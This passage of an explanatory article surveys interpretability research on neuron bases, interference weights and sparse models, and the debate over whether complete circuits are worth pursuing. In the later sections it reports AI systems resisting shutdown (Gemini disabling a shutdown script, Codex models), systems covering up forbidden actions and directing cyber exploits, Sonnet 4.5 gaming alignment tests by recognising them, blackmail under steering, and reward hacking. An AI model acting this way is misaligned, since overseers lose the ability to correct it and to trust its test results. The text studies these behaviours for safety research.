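The choice of units can change the circuit for a given prompt, as the two transcoder graphs for the Copenhagen prompt showed. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and need no separate training. Researchers had largely abandoned them as units because so many seemed to mix unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

Several recent studies challenge that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common kind of feature dictionary, and used them for circuit tracing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread its main examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about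 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

In this account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated meanings often has a history that connects them. One neuron detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations the count includes.

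Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP units for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those units' activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, from which another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. When that model used the description to simulate a removed neuron's strong activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

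The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is a fairly easy test. A description such as "place names in Colorado" would separate most relevant passages from random ones, but it wouldn't describe what the neuron contributes to an answer. The simulation result is stronger evidence, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Even a circuit of readable neurons can be too large to follow if a decision uses thousands of them.

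### Connections that do not help the model

Even if every unit is perfectly interpretable, some connections between units may be accidental. Components communicate through a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so unrelated features overlap there. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see these accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one prompt at a time. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this obstacle.

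Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) examines the problem in a trained one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the model's MLP with transcoder features and calculated a "virtual weight" for every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights.

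One weight connects the token "IN" to "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" directly to an output token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", this weight supports a wrong ending, but other parts of the model outweigh it. The researchers call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions "interference weights".

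They measured a weight's helpfulness by removing it and checking whether predictions got worse. They also estimated its effectiveness, or how much it changes the predictions in either direction:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to each token's score, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 and the second about 0.026. The second weight makes a smaller contribution but is about 130 times as effective, because its token was much more likely to be chosen.

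Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Large weights were not reliably helpful, so a circuit drawn from the largest ones could include connections that never matter and omit important ones. The most effective weights were mostly helpful, but some were harmful. The helpful virtual weights also outnumbered the original model's parameters, so removing the interference makes the graph smaller but still leaves millions of connections.

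The researchers used transcoder features partly because they regard neurons as usually polysemantic, and because they found weights between features easier to interpret than weights between neurons in earlier work. This conflicts with Goodfire's conclusion, but findings about neurons in a tiny one-layer model may not apply to a model with billions of parameters.

### Training models to have small circuits

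Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to isolate. In November 2025, OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be zero. A zero weight removes a connection, so each remaining part has fewer inputs and outputs. The researchers trained these models on Python code and pruned them further to find a circuit for each task.

Making more of a model's parameters zero, while holding the total number fixed, improved interpretability but made the model worse at predicting text. A circuit in a sparse model also explains only that model. An ordinary model could do the same task differently, just as Llama-3-8B spreads number comparisons over more components than the Qwen models do.

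The researchers also coupled a sparse model's internal representations to those of an ordinary model, so that the sparse model could stand in for it. As with a transcoder, a close match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism. If a sparse counterpart of Qwen3-4B used the last digit of the total to reach the parity verdict, a researcher would still need to change that digit's representation in Qwen3-4B and check whether the verdict changed accordingly.

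## Is a complete circuit worth pursuing?

No circuit described so far in a large language model has passed a full set of completeness tests. Finding one that did would take far more work than training a probe or steering a model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer models, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. Other researchers still defend the original aim. Much of the disagreement is about what explanations of models are for.

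### What a complete circuit could add

A monitor could warn that Qwen3-4B is about to answer "no" on the parity task by watching the components that check the last digit of the total. If the model uses these components for 98% of its "no" answers in testing and counts the odd numbers for the rest, the monitor catches 98% of them. If users then send prompts that make the model count half the time, the monitor catches only about half, and the developers could not have predicted this from the test results. A circuit that included both routes would have shown them that they needed to watch both. The same gap would matter much more in a monitor for deception.

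*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares fully understanding a model to using a debugger. Programmers can look for a bug by adding print statements, but these reveal only a little at a time and may point to the wrong explanation. With a debugger, they often see at once that several of their assumptions were false. Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view, expects understanding to help most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming against its developers.

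Gao also argues that future models may be very different from current ones. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time. Researchers who know why it works have a better chance of telling which changes would break it.

Useful predictions don't always require a complete circuit. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2 small, even though their circuit had failed their own completeness test. A circuit that is complete for one set of prompts may also be wrong for others. One reader of Gao's essay asked whether the relevant inputs might divide into many small groups, each with its own mechanistic explanation, rather than share a single one. This is plausible because different sentence templates can activate different circuits. A researcher would then also need to know which group a new prompt belonged to in order to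 predict the answer.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that they were "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", including their own. The obstacles they list include features spread across layers, persistent errors in feature dictionaries, and self-repair that obscures the results of interventions. Another is that models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the computation much more complicated. There has been some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but the team sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

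One of their examples is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but they couldn't say how much a lower error mattered. They learned more by trying to use the features. They had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it has information about a person.

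The team now starts from a practical goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, and picks a task on current models to measure progress towards it. It tries simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't examine its activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

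Nanda and colleagues still call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and value work that uses a model's internals to explain a particular behaviour or uncover an unexpected one. They would welcome a complex method that beat simpler ones on a useful task. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected basic research to do.

They also suspect that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If so, partial methods succeed because they find the clear structure, and most of the extra work needed to find a complete circuit would go into the heuristics.

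### Anthropic's reasons a year later

Lindsey (2026) announced a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

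One reason to pursue a complete circuit is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the need for monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent.

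The team also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find the root cause, the team often has to work out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape the alignment of future models. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

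These reasons partly weaken the advice from DeepMind, whose researchers had found reading the chain of thought convenient and surprisingly informative. If models write down less of their reasoning, simple methods like this will miss more of it. That is a reason to look inside models, but a good probe may be enough for that, without a complete circuit.

Some of Anthropic's recent work improves the readouts of the Jacobian lens, which averages over many token positions, including some that add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) group the activations at each layer, fit a separate matrix to each group, and mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. Their version more reliably recovers the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

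In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations in ordinary sentences instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

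*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model writing the descriptions may make things up. The auditors' independent checks answer this objection for the findings they covered, but a monitor that produced thousands of descriptions a day would need another safeguard.

### The case for continuing

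Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to the DeepMind essay that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Before they had thought of their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues had already conceded that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but they think too many researchers are drawn to it. Neither side has much data to support its view. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on the ambitious agenda.

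*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every interpretability method has to beat simpler methods that ignore the model's internals, the work that continues will be whatever improves the score, even if it explains little.

Gao argues that ambitious research does have good measures of progress. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the proposed explanation. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and can gradually make them stricter.

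As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuit for the Mary-and-John task with those from OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The older circuit, from Wang and colleagues, has 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 each) and doesn't explain the MLP layers. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat harder test, in which the OpenAI researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts for the same task, which can preserve what those prompts share, such as the need for a name.

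The comparison isn't entirely fair, as Gao acknowledges, because OpenAI trained its models to have sparse connections. Gao hopes to extend the approach to existing models and suggests that the field could eventually produce an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. That would be a major achievement, but researchers would still be a long way from explaining a current model.

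A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out any hidden structure that would invalidate the answer, which takes the full detail of the model. One could settle for an answer that is very probably right, but self-repair and components that work against the answer make even this difficult. The commenter wondered what would then distinguish the ambitious approach from the pragmatic one.

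Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that partial methods may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a probe, they may teach it to hide the signal. An explanation of the whole mechanism might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the problem at its source. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has a complete circuit for a large model to test it on.

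### The evidence that different uses need

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats monitoring and control as separate uses of interpretability. The two need different evidence, and most uses of interpretability need less than a complete circuit.

| Use | Evidence that may be enough | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a coming answer | A readout that is accurate on the kinds of prompts it will meet | What produced the answer |
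| Change the answer | An intervention that works on new prompts, beats random changes and has tolerable side effects | Whether the model normally reaches the answer this way |
| Identify one cause | A targeted change that alters the behaviour, with controls for other explanations | Which other causes contribute |
| Predict answers to new prompts | A mechanism whose predictions hold on prompts unlike the original ones | Which prompts trigger a different mechanism |
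| Rule out every other cause | A circuit that passes the tests of completeness | The effect of untested prompts and knockouts |

Monitoring for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, belongs in the first row. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. A developer using such a probe needs to know how often it misses cheating and how often it raises false alarms. The developer can measure both without tracing the signal's causes, but has to measure them again whenever the model or its tasks change.

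Changing behaviour is harder because a feature can look relevant but have no effect. Goel and colleagues tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues studied. Haiku normally recognises this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one feature made it resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The effective feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, whereas the others were connected to features for merely discussing it.

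This shows that the feature can cause blackmail in Haiku, but not that desperation would be the cause if Haiku blackmailed someone without steering. A developer who wanted to claim that nothing in the model could lead to blackmail would need the evidence in the last row.

### A misalignment rate of zero

Nanda and colleagues' main example is an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that made considerable progress with partial evidence. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

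Lindsey's team made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have studied for years, worked no better.

The experiment showed that Sonnet's good behaviour depended on something the vector changed. It was also good evidence that the score of zero was misleading, and Anthropic didn't need a circuit to see that it should stop relying on that score.

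It is less certain why the vector worked. Nanda and colleagues point out that it could contain concepts related to misalignment, and so might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. Several other vectors also stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. The successful vector must therefore have done more than suppress these remarks. It may have removed a suspicion of being tested that the others left in place, or added something of its own.

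One could check this by applying the same vector in realistic situations where Sonnet shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the vector only removes suspicion, it should make little difference there. If misaligned behaviour rises just as much, the vector is probably adding it. This check still relies on a readout of suspicion, which could miss some cases.

The 8% rate is also not an estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. The steering only partly solved the problem, so some awareness of the tests may have remained and kept the rate down. If the vector added misaligned behaviour, the rate would be too high instead. To show that awareness no longer affected the answers, the researchers would have to rule out every other route by which it could, which is a claim about completeness. To apply the rate to real use, they would also have to show that the test scenarios resemble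 it, which no circuit could establish.
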